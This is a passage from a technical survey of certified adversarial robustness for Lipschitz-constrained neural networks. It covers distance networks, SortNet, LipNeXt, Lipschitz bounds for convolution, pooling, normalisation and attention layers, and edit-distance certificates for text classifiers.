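The gradient of ‖x − w‖∞ has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, at the coordinate where x and w differ most. Backpropagation from a class score therefore follows one path through the network, and at almost every image the score depends to first order on a single pixel value. The gradient keeps its full ℓ1 norm along this path, so training is difficult because the gradient is sparse, not because it shrinks. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network directly from random weights, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in an epoch (one pass through the training data).

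To fix this, they trained with ‖x − w‖p and gradually raised p. The gradient at coordinate i is proportional to |xᵢ − wᵢ|^(p−1), so at p = 8, a coordinate with half the largest difference receives 1/128 of the largest gradient instead of zero. For CIFAR-10, they trained for 100 epochs at p = 8, raised p to 1,000 over the next 650, and used the exact ℓ∞ distance for the last 50. Certified accuracy at radius 8/255 rose from 7.0% to 32.6%.

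Other standard techniques also needed changes:

- Batch normalisation rescales each unit, which would change the Lipschitz constant, so they only subtract the mean.
- Deep networks trained poorly from random weights. Setting the diagonal weights to −10 makes each layer start close to the identity, and ten-layer networks then reached 68.8% training accuracy instead of 58.7%.
- Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the ℓ2 norm of the weights, lowered certified accuracy to 29.0%. Penalising their ℓp norm, with the current p, raised it to 33.3%.

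Adding a small ordinary network on top of the distance network raised certified accuracy further, to 35.4%. A perturbation of size ε moves each of the distance network's outputs by at most ε, so interval bounds can certify the added layers.

### A different loss

A layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs can expand ℓ∞ distances by a factor of d^(1/p). For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, these factors multiply to about 570 at p = 8 and 1.05 at p = 1,000. Because p is raised gradually during training, a large margin early in training does not indicate robustness.

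Zhang and colleagues found that this undermined the original loss, a hinge loss that penalises each image until its margin reaches a threshold θ. Certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a margin just above 16/255, but the original experiments used θ = 80/255, which only 1.6% of training images reached. For the others, the loss was θ minus the margin, so training maximised the average margin, and raising the margin of an already certified image lowered the loss as much as raising that of an uncertified one. Thresholds of 48/255 or less lowered certified accuracy even on the training images.

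The new loss combines cross-entropy with a clipped hinge loss. Cross-entropy rewards correct classification while p is small and the Lipschitz constant is large. Its weight falls to zero as p grows, leaving the hinge term to increase the margins of images the network already classifies correctly. With the same architecture, certified accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.1%.

The new loss did not work as well with more classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 11.0% certified accuracy at radius 1/255, compared with 16.3% for the earlier distance network with an ordinary network on top.

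### SortNet

A distance neuron uses only the largest coordinate of |x − w|. SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility theorem for coordinatewise activations, can use all of them:

u(x) = w · sort(σ(x + b)), with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

Here σ is a 1-Lipschitz coordinatewise activation, and each unit has its own vector b. Adding b, applying σ, sorting, and taking the inner product with w never increase ℓ∞ distances, so every layer is 1-Lipschitz. If σ is the absolute value and w = (1, 0, …, 0), the unit is a distance neuron. If σ is the identity, SortNet can reproduce any GroupSort network on a bounded set.

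Because every unit has its own b, a layer with 5,120 units would have to sort 5,120 different vectors. Zhang and colleagues avoid this during training by fixing the weights as

w_k = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), for some ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1,

and choosing σ so that the entries to be sorted are non-negative. They then drop each entry at random with probability ρ and take the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest entry is the maximum exactly when it survives and the k − 1 larger ones do not, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). The average over random drops is therefore the weighted sum. For the entries 5, 3 and 1 with ρ = 1/2, the sum is 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 3.375. After dropping, the maximum is 5, 3, 1 or 0 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which also averages 3.375.

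A training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 14 seconds, compared with 19 for a distance network. In exchange, training no longer learns w. Zhang and colleagues choose a single ρ by validation and leave learned weights to future work.

### Certified accuracy in ℓ∞

The table gives certified accuracies from the comparison in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 SortNet paper. Interval training computes a range for every unit and trains on the worst case within those ranges. CROWN-IBP combines these ranges with linear bounds, and COLT uses a mixed-integer solver for certification.

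| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin with ∞-norm constraints | 79.0% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Distance network, original loss | 97.7% | 92.6% | 50.9% | 33.3% |
| Distance network, new loss | 98.0% | 93.2% | 54.1% | 40.1% |
| SortNet | 98.1% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| Interval training, best version | 98.0% | 93.1% | 52.9% | 35.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, best version | 97.8% | 93.0% | 54.0% | 33.4% |
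| COLT | 97.1% | 85.7% | 60.5% | 27.5% |

SortNet had the highest certified accuracy in every column except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where COLT was almost four points better. COLT also had higher ordinary accuracy there (78.4% versus 66.0%), but it took about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet.

The ranking in the table is from 2022 and is not current. Architecture research has since concentrated on ℓ2. In the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues, every layer in its table of constructions has a Euclidean guarantee.

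At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, SortNet classified 41.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack and certified 40.4%, so a perfect certifier could raise the same network's certified accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The network's main weakness is its accuracy on unperturbed images, which is 54.8%. Brau and colleagues cite a network without certificates that reached 74% under attack at the same radius after training on 300 million generated images, although a stronger attack could lower that figure.

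SortNet also scales poorly to harder data. On ImageNet reduced to 64-by-64 pixels, its largest version classified 14.8% of images correctly and certified 9.5% at a radius of 1/255. The best earlier method in the comparison certified 8.7%.

### LipNeXt and the current ℓ2 results

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains 1-Lipschitz networks for ℓ2 with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier orthogonal networks compute their weights from unconstrained parameters at every training step. LipNeXt instead updates an orthogonal matrix X directly, multiplying it by exp(Δ) for a small skew-symmetric Δ. Because Δ is small, a few terms of the exponential series are usually enough.

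The shortest version, I + Δ + Δ²/2, is slightly expansive. An eigenvalue iθ of Δ gives a singular value of √(1 + θ⁴/4), which exceeds 1 by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the step sizes where LipNeXt uses this version. Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch to stop such errors from accumulating.

LipNeXt contains no convolutions. It mixes neighbouring image positions by shifting a quarter of the channels by one pixel, split equally among four directions. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

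Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the image's edges. It states that such a convolution preserves Euclidean distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds for k-by-k kernels if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels in each direction. A distance-preserving kernel must be orthogonal to all its shifted copies, but in an image of that size, a kernel with several nonzero entries has a shifted copy that overlaps it in just one pair of nonzero entries, so the two are not orthogonal. The theorem can fail on smaller images. On images three pixels wide, for example, the one-row kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances.

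The next table gives CIFAR-10 results in ℓ2. BRONet is the block-reflector network of Lai and colleagues, and AOL uses almost orthogonal layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
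| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The GloRo network reached 58.4% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 in 2021, and the best result is now 81.7%. Much of the gain comes from extra training images generated by a diffusion model, which raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. Moving from BRONet to a LipNeXt more than seven times larger added 1 to 3 points. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

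On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255 and classified 57.0% correctly without perturbation. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had certified 37.6%, or 40.7% with generated images. At radius 1, a separately trained LipNeXt of the same size certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

### Comparing results across norms

LipNeXt's 81.7% and SortNet's 40.4% are not comparable because they were measured against very different perturbations. LipNeXt's figure is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which, by the conversion in the first section, guarantees an ℓ∞ radius less than a tenth of the 8/255 used for SortNet.

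A fair comparison requires converting both results to the same norm. LipNeXt's largest ℓ2 radius, 108/255, guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, so LipNeXt certifies at least 55.8% of images at that ℓ∞ radius. SortNet's best result at 2/255, with a small ordinary network on top, is 56.9%. At this small radius, the ℓ2 network nearly matches one designed for ℓ∞, though it is far larger and uses generated images. The ℓ2 results in the table can't be used for a comparison at 8/255, because the conversion needs an ℓ2 radius about four times the largest one listed.

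### Other values of p

For ℓ1, Kuang and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with a penalty on the ℓ1 product bound (see the section on activation functions). These are deterministic Lipschitz networks, but on a much smaller scale than SortNet or LipNeXt. An ℓ2 certificate also holds in ℓ1 at the same radius, but a radius of 36/255 is small for ℓ1, for which Croce and Hein used a radius of 2 on CIFAR-10.

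Zhang and colleagues point out that AdderNet, an earlier network built from ℓ1 distances, has no robustness guarantee. Its designers wanted to avoid multiplications. Its batch normalisation rescales the units, and even without this rescaling, a layer of ℓ1-distance neurons can expand ℓ1 distances by a factor equal to its width.

Changing only the first layer adapts a distance network to any p. When the input changes by δ, a neuron ‖x − w‖p changes by at most ‖δ‖p, so a layer of these neurons is 1-Lipschitz from ℓp to ℓ∞. If every later layer uses ℓ∞ distances, the certified ℓp radius is again half the margin. The pyramid and nearest-neighbour constructions still work if ℓp distances from the input replace the ℓ∞ distances. The papers on distance networks and SortNet use finite p only as a training aid and report certificates only for ℓ∞, so it is unknown how well such a network would train.

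For p between 2 and ∞, converting existing certificates may be good enough. Converting a CIFAR-10 certificate from ℓ2 to ℓ4 divides its radius by 3072^(1/4), or about 7.4. LipNeXt, trained without generated images, has a certified accuracy of 58.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255, which therefore also holds at an ℓ4 radius of 9.7/255. SortNet's ℓ∞ certificates hold in ℓ4 at the same radius, but they cover only 40.4% of images at 8/255. A network trained for ℓ4 would have to beat the converted ℓ2 result to be worthwhile.

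### Whether ℓp certificates are worth having

Mangal and colleagues defend research on ℓp certificates against several objections. One is that ℓp balls model real attacks poorly. They are too narrow because a real attacker can rotate an image or put a sticker on an object, and too broad because they include changes that require control of every input value. Another is that companies deploy models known to be vulnerable and rarely adopt certified defences. A third is that a classifier is usually one part of a larger system, so making it robust may not make the system safe.

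Their main reply is that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement. If an imperceptible change to the pixels can alter a prediction, the model is unlikely to withstand stronger attacks. They also argue that nobody can formally define which images look alike to people, so a precise guarantee needs a simpler notion of distance. The first argument is a good reason to reject models that fail the test, but passing it guarantees little about other attacks. For example, shifting a black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

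The Lipschitz argument also works with distances other than ℓp norms, provided every layer can be bounded in the chosen distance. For example, Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier with certificates for the number of character edits, a more natural measure for text.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification do not conflict in principle if the classes are well separated. The nearest-neighbour network for CIFAR-10 illustrates this on a finite dataset. But these results show only that a suitable network exists. Training was still far from finding one for ℓ∞ in 2022, when SortNet's ordinary accuracy was 54.8%. LipNeXt's 92.7% shows that the loss of accuracy can be much smaller at the radii common in ℓ2.

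Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how a deployed system will perform on similar data. To protect an individual prediction, the system must check it at inference time and withhold the answer if the check fails. Lipschitz networks suit this well because the check requires only the margin. On data like CIFAR-10, a SortNet that answered only when it could certify a radius of 8/255 would answer about 40% of inputs correctly. Whether that is useful depends on what the system can do with the inputs it declines.

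## Attention, normalisation, pooling, convolution and residual layers

The product bound extends to any network whose layers all have known Lipschitz constants. For convolution, pooling and residual layers, these constants are easy to compute or bound, though several depend strongly on the norm. Layer normalisation has a finite but very large constant, and the standard attention layer of transformers has no finite constant in any ℓp norm. Researchers have designed attention layers with finite constants, but so far these have helped training more than certification.

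### Convolution

A convolution slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image. Each output is a weighted sum of nearby inputs from all input channels. The layer therefore multiplies its input by a large matrix that repeats the same weights in shifted positions.

Each row of this matrix contains the kernel entries that feed one output, so the ∞-norm is the largest sum of absolute kernel entries feeding one output channel. Each column contains the entries through which one input acts, so the 1-norm is the largest sum of absolute kernel entries leaving one input channel. Neither norm depends on the image size, provided the image is large enough. With a stride of two, the layer computes only every second output, which removes rows but leaves the others unchanged. The ∞-norm therefore stays the same, while the 1-norm can fall.

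A convolution's spectral norm is harder to compute. If the kernel wraps around at the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits the layer into independent blocks, one per spatial frequency, so a 32-by-32 image gives 1,024 blocks. As Brau and colleagues explain, each block is a small complex matrix that acts only on the channels, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 exactly when every block has spectral norm at most 1. More generally, the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among the blocks.

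For the one-dimensional kernel (1, 2, −1), the block at frequency ω is a single number of magnitude 2√(1 + sin² ω). The spectral norm is therefore at most 2√2, or about 2.83. The 1-norm and the ∞-norm are both 4, so interpolating between them would give a weaker upper bound of 4 on the spectral norm.

Many networks pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around, and a norm calculated with wrapping can then be too small. For example, on a two-pixel image, wrapping makes the kernel entries 1 and −1 cancel, which leaves a norm of 2. The zero-padded layer has the matrix [[2, −1], [1, 2]], whose norm is √5, or about 2.24. A certifier can get a valid upper bound by adding enough zeros around the image before wrapping it, or by maximising over all frequencies. The second method gives about 2.83 here, and its bound holds for every image size.

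### Pooling

Pooling replaces each small window of an image with one number per channel, usually the window's maximum or its average. The maximum changes by at most the largest change within the window, which is at most the ℓp norm of the window's changes. If the windows do not overlap, summing the p-th powers over all windows counts each input at most once, so max pooling is 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm.

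If up to k windows share an input, the sum counts that input up to k times, and the constant is at most k^(1/p). Pauli and colleagues note that AlexNet uses overlapping windows. These windows are 3 by 3 with a stride of two, so some inputs belong to four of them. When such an input is the largest in all four, changing it changes all four outputs equally, and the layer attains the bound.

For the average of m inputs, Hölder's inequality gives a constant of m^(−1/p) without overlap.

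| Pooling layer | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, 2×2 windows, no overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum, 3×3 windows, stride 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average, 2×2 windows, no overlap | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Using a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every pooling layer would be sound in ℓ∞, but in ℓ2 it would overstate the certified radii of a network with AlexNet's pooling windows by up to a factor of two per pooling layer.

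### Residual layers

A residual layer computes x + f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant L, the triangle inequality gives the layer a constant of at most 1 + L in any norm. The function f(x) = Lx attains this bound, but f(x) = −Lx gives only |1 − L|. The bound does not account for the direction of the correction, and any looseness compounds across layers. With L = 1, the product bound for 20 residual layers is 2²⁰, or about a million.

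If f is 1-Lipschitz, two changes to the residual layer x + f(x) lower its Lipschitz bound in every norm. The first scales f down. With x + f(x)/20, the bound for 20 layers falls to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. The second replaces the sum with a weighted average, (1 − α)x + αf(x) with α between 0 and 1, which is 1-Lipschitz.

The convex-potential layer achieves a constant of 1 in ℓ2 by fixing the direction of the correction. For a weight vector w and a bias b, it computes

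x − (2/‖w‖₂²) w relu(w·x + b),

which is a step of gradient descent on a convex function. Let d be the difference between two inputs, a = w·d, and c the resulting change in the output of the ReLU. ReLU is slope-restricted on [0, 1], so c(a − c) ≥ 0. Expanding the square then gives

‖d − (2c/‖w‖₂²) w‖₂² = ‖d‖₂² − 4c(a − c)/‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖d‖₂².

The same argument works for a matrix W. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) recalls that x − τWᵀrelu(Wx + b) is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 for every step size τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖₂². A variant called SLL, which Brau and colleagues also describe, gives each hidden unit its own step size, 2 divided by the sum of absolute values in the unit's row of WWᵀ, so it does not need the spectral norm.

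These proofs depend on the inner product, and the guarantee fails in other norms. For w = (1, 2) and an active ReLU, the layer's Jacobian is

[[0.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.6]].

This matrix is a reflection, so it preserves Euclidean length, but its 1-norm and ∞-norm are both 1.4. Twenty such layers would have a product bound of about 840 in ℓ∞. Shorter steps do not restore the guarantee, because with a step of τ instead of 2/5, the first row has an absolute sum of |1 − τ| + 2τ, which exceeds 1 for every positive τ.

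In ℓ∞, a positive step can work only if w has a single nonzero entry or two nonzero entries of equal magnitude. With w = (1, −1), the layer sorts a pair of coordinates, as MaxMin does. For more general layers in ℓ∞, the weighted average is safer. It also matches Kuang and Lin's theorem, because a short time step of their system −γx + φ(x) is a weighted average of x and φ(x)/γ.

### Averaged operators

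A map is non-expansive if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. It is averaged if it has the form

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αR(x)

for some non-expansive R and some α strictly between 0 and 1. In ℓ2, a map with α = 1/2 is firmly non-expansive. The firmly non-expansive maps are exactly those that satisfy the inequality for proximal maps in Goujon's proof, ‖Δ′‖₂² ≤ ⟨Δ′, Δ⟩.

ReLU is averaged with α = 1/2, because relu(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. Every coordinatewise activation σ with slopes in [0, 1] is also averaged with α = 1/2, because 2σ(x) − x has slopes between −1 and 1. MaxMin is not averaged for any α below 1. It can map two inputs that differ by (1, −1) to outputs that differ by (−1, 1), so R would have to stretch the input difference by a factor of (2 − α)/α, which is more than 1.

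Combettes and Pesquet used averaged operators to tighten the product bound. For ReLU, this amounts to the splitting that Badings and colleagues use. For a network W₂σ(W₁x) with α = 1/2, replacing σ by its two halves gives

Lipschitz constant ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

This holds in every norm in which R is non-expansive, which for ReLU includes every ℓp norm. For the network from the first section that applies [[1, 1], [1, −1]] before and after a ReLU, the ℓ∞ bound is ½ · 2 + ½ · 4 = 3, halfway between the true constant of 2 and the product bound of 4. The computation grows exponentially with depth, because h hidden layers produce 2^h terms.

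In ℓ2, an averaged map shortens the difference between two inputs unless it leaves that difference unchanged, so it cannot preserve distances by rotating or reflecting. The convex-potential layer is averaged for every positive step below 2/‖W‖₂² and firmly non-expansive at half that value, so it allows reflections only when the step equals 2/‖W‖₂².

### Normalisation

At inference time, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation and applies a learned scale. The layer's Lipschitz constant in every ℓp norm is the largest resulting scale factor.

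Layer normalisation computes the mean μ and variance σ² from the current input. In a transformer, the input is a sequence of tokens, vectors that represent pieces of text or patches of an image, and the layer normalises each token separately:

LN(x) = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε),

followed by a learned scale and shift for each coordinate. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021), the appendix derives the Jacobian. Without the learned scale, it is

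(I − 11ᵀ/D − ρvvᵀ)/√(σ² + ε),

where D is the number of coordinates, 1 is the all-ones vector, v is the unit vector in the direction of x − μ, and ρ = σ²/(σ² + ε). The matrix in brackets has eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 gain is therefore at most 1/√(σ² + ε), and directions perpendicular to both 1 and v attain it.

The gain of layer normalisation grows as the coordinates of a token become more alike. For ε = 0.00001, it is about 1 at a standard deviation of 1, about 10 at 0.1, and about 95 at 0.01, and it reaches 316 when all coordinates are equal. Two such layers can therefore multiply a product bound by 100,000. With ε = 0, the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

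For ℓ∞, Kim and colleagues prove a bound that grows roughly in proportion to D, which they describe as loose. A factor of √D suffices, because the matrix in brackets has spectral norm at most 1, so each of its rows has Euclidean length at most 1 and absolute sum at most √D. For D = 512, this reduces the factor from about 512 to 22.6. A certifier can tighten the bound further if it can prove that the variance stays above some positive value near a given input.

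### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, up to linear maps. The layer scores each pair of tokens i and j by taking the inner product of the query of i, a linear function of token i, and the key of j, a linear function of token j. For each i, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

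Attention is hard to bound because its scores multiply tokens by each other and so can change arbitrarily fast. The softmax itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in every ℓp norm. If its output is p, the i-th row of its Jacobian has absolute sum 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The Jacobian is symmetric, so the column sums obey the same limit, and the bound for every ℓp norm follows by interpolation.

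Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz in any ℓp norm. The idea is clearest when each of the N tokens is a single number. The i-th output is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to e^(a xᵢ xⱼ)

for some nonzero constant a. If xᵢ = 0, all of its scores are zero, and fᵢ is the plain average of the tokens. Moving xᵢ away from zero shifts weight towards tokens at one end of the range, and it does so faster the more spread out they are. The derivative at xᵢ = 0 is

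∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance is unbounded. For the tokens 0, R and −R with a = 1, the derivative is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The induced p→p norm of a matrix is at least the absolute value of any of its entries, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists for any p. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not generally help, because some other token then has a query of zero.

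### Attention on bounded inputs

Attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, and pixel values are bounded. The size of the constant depends on the norm. For scalar tokens between −R and R, the absolute values of the entries in each row of the Jacobian sum to at most 1 + 2|a|R², so the ℓ∞ constant is at most this value for any number of tokens.

The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of attention can grow with the sequence length N. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that on any bounded set it is at most a constant factor times √N, and that this rate is tight for reasonable sequence lengths. For example, take 999 tokens with value 4 and one with value 8, and let a = 1. Every token puts almost all of its attention weight on the largest one, so moving that token moves all 1,000 outputs by nearly the same amount. The output change is therefore about √1000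 ≈ 32 times the input change in ℓ2, about 1,000 times in ℓ1, and about equal to it in ℓ∞.

Kim and colleagues point out two difficulties with relying on bounded inputs. The Lipschitz constant may be finite but too large to be useful, and the input range of each attention layer depends on the weights of all earlier layers. Passing the inputs through a sigmoid would give them a fixed range, but gradients vanish where the sigmoid saturates.

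Local bounds can help when a few tokens receive most of the attention weight. If nearly all of token i's weight is on one token, the variance under those weights is close to zero, and so are the problematic terms of the Jacobian. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, a 2025 paper on transformers, derives a local Lipschitz bound that depends on the attention weights in this way.

### Attention based on distances

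Kim and colleagues also proposed an attention layer with a global Lipschitz constant. It replaces the inner product of query and key with the negative of their squared distance, and computes both with the same linear map. If the maps differ, all the distances from one token can be equal even when the tokens are far apart, and the derivative is unbounded again.

In suitably scaled coordinates yⱼ, the weights are now proportional to exp(−‖yⱼ − yᵢ‖₂²). A distant token can no longer cause a large derivative, because its weight falls faster than its squared distance grows. Kim and colleagues prove that

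Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖yⱼ − yᵢ‖₂² ≤ c, where c · e^(c+1) = N − 1.

In the worst case, all the other tokens are at the same squared distance, 1 + c. For 1,000 tokens, c is only about 4.4, and it grows a little more slowly than log N. The same c also limits the variance that made dot-product attention unbounded.

| Norm | Growth of the bound with N | Bound for 1,000 single-number tokens and weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
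| ℓ∞ | log N | 18.7 |
| ℓ2 | √N log N | 590 |

For ℓ1, Kim and colleagues cite a bound of order √(D log N) by Vuckovic and colleagues. They also searched numerically for the inputs where the slope is steepest. In ℓ∞, the steepest slopes they found grew with log N at nearly the same rate as the bound. In ℓ2, the steepest slopes also seemed to grow only like log N, so the factor of √N in the ℓ2 bound may be an artefact of the proof.

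Distance-based attention worked about as well as ordinary attention in a small test. Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character of English text at a fixed learning rate. Ordinary attention reached a best test loss of 1.017 with 8 layers and failed to train with more than 10 layers. Distance-based attention reached 1.008 with 12 layers. Dividing each attention layer by its ℓ∞ bound raised the loss considerably in shallow networks, but the loss was 1.029 with 16 layers. The experiment did not measure certified robustness.

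### Lipschitz transformers

Transformers also contain layer normalisation and residual connections, so making the attention layers Lipschitz does not by itself make the whole network Lipschitz. *LipsFormer* (2023) replaces all three. It computes attention scores from cosine similarity, which always lies between −1 and 1. It replaces layer normalisation with centring, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Centring has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ2 and 2(D − 1)/D in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, so it avoids layer normalisation's factor of 316. The residual layers multiply their corrections by small weights. On ImageNet, a small version reached 82.7% accuracy without the gradual increase in learning rate that transformers usually need at the start of training.

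Furuya and colleagues, in their February 2026 paper, build attention in the same way as the convex-potential layer. For a fixed set of context tokens y, a query token x becomes

x − η · (weighted average of Ay),

with weights proportional to e^⟨x, Ay⟩. This is a gradient step on a convex function of x, and its Jacobian is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of Ay under the weights. In ordinary attention, this kind of covariance makes the Jacobian unbounded. Here it is subtracted from the identity, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x for ℓ2 if η is at most 2 divided by the largest value of ‖Ay‖₂².

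In practice the context changes as well, because an attacker can alter every token. Furuya and colleagues measure this change with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that tokens must move to turn one context into another. They prove that the output has a finite Lipschitz constant C₂ with respect to this distance. If the combined perturbation to all n tokens has Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, the tokens move by at most ‖δ‖₂/√n on average. The output for one token therefore moves by at most (1 + C₂/√n)‖δ‖₂. A certifier would need a value for C₂, but the theorem only shows that one exists.

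Their main theorem is that, on a bounded domain, these transformers can approximate any scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C > 0. The proof extends the lattice argument that Anil and colleagues used for MaxMin networks. The architecture does not enforce these constants, because the linear maps at the start and end of the network have no norm constraint. The theorem is therefore restricted to networks that satisfy both conditions. Furuya and colleagues also note that the largest safe η depends on the range of each layer's inputs, which is hard to determine. They leave open the case of vector outputs, which Goujon has since settled for fully connected ReLU networks in ℓ2 but not for transformers.

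Other recent designs include LipShiFT, a certified vision transformer based on shifts, and a 1-Lipschitz attention layer built from proximal maps. But as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. The strongest ℓ2 results in the previous section come from LipNeXt, which borrows the overall layout of transformers but omits attention. Hu and colleagues say this is because the Lipschitz constant of attention is not straightforward to control.

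Adding random noise is another way to certify a transformer, and it needs a Lipschitz bound only for the layers before the noise. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) tests where to add it. Noise added directly after the patch embedding, the linear layer that turns image patches into tokens, behaved as the theory predicts. Noise added after an attention layer left accuracy unchanged at every noise level and produced no certificates, because the network had learned during training to absorb it. Gaussian noise reduced accuracy gradually, but Laplace noise could reduce it to chance even at the lowest level.

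### Edit distance for text

Text has no natural ℓp norm, because its characters are discrete and its length can vary. A common alternative is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The Lipschitz argument still applies to this distance. If each edit changes the margin by at most G, fewer than margin/G edits cannot change the prediction.

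Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, apply this idea to convolutional text classifiers. The classifier turns each character into a vector, applies a convolution and a ReLU, adds up the outputs over all positions, and computes class scores with a linear layer. To measure distances inside the network, they use the ERP distance, which charges ‖u − v‖p for replacing a vector u with v and ‖u‖p for inserting or deleting u. For a convolution with kernel matrices K₁, …, K_q, their theorem gives

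G = ‖w_y − w_j‖p* · (‖K₁‖p + … + ‖K_q‖p) · M,

where w_y and w_j are the output weights of the two classes, and M is the largest norm of any character vector or difference between two of them.

The theorem is incorrect for insertions and deletions. Inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the ERP distance, but it separates neighbours that the convolution would otherwise combine. For example, the kernel (1, 1) maps (1, 1) to (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 1). The inputs are at distance 0 and the outputs are at distance 2.

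The error can affect a complete classifier. For example, a classifier can represent the letter a by 1 and b by 0, apply a kernel of 12 entries that alternate between 1 and −1, and score one class by the sum of the ReLU outputs and the other by zero. For a text that repeats "ab" 12 times, inserting an "a" in the middle lowers the margin by 15, which is more than the theorem's bound of 12. A similar example in ℓ1 contradicts the theorem for kernels of width 10, which the experiments use for three of the four datasets.

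For a single convolution, multiplying G by the kernel width q makes the bound sound. An insertion replaces q − 1 windows with q new ones. Pairing each old window with a new one leaves one new window unpaired, and each pair contributes at most the original G, as does the unpaired window. With a kernel width of 10, certifying one edit would then require ten times the margin.

The published results therefore need caution. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four topics, the best classifier was correct on 74.8% of texts. The method's reported certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two, and it took about 0.01 seconds per text. Testing every possible single edit took 29 seconds per text and gave a certified accuracy of 62.1%. The 62.1% figure does not depend on the theorem, but no exhaustive test supports the 13.9% figure for two edits.

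Keeping the Lipschitz constant small also reduced accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, ordinary training gave 87.2% accuracy in ℓ2 but no certified texts. The constrained classifier reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. Most transformers group characters into tokens, and a Lipschitz analysis would have to include this step. Transformers that read single characters tend to perform poorly, and dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant. *CERT-ED* (2024) avoids the need for a Lipschitz constant by using randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. Its certificate also covers insertions, deletions and replacements, with replacements being the worst case. However,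 the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each prediction requires many runs of the network.

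## What a machine-checked certifier would have to prove

A certificate can be false because the theorem behind it is wrong, as with the edit-distance bound in the previous section, or because the program implements the theorem incorrectly. A machine-checked certifier guards against both. Its programmers state in a formal language what a certificate means, and a proof checker accepts the program only if every certificate the program can issue satisfies that statement.

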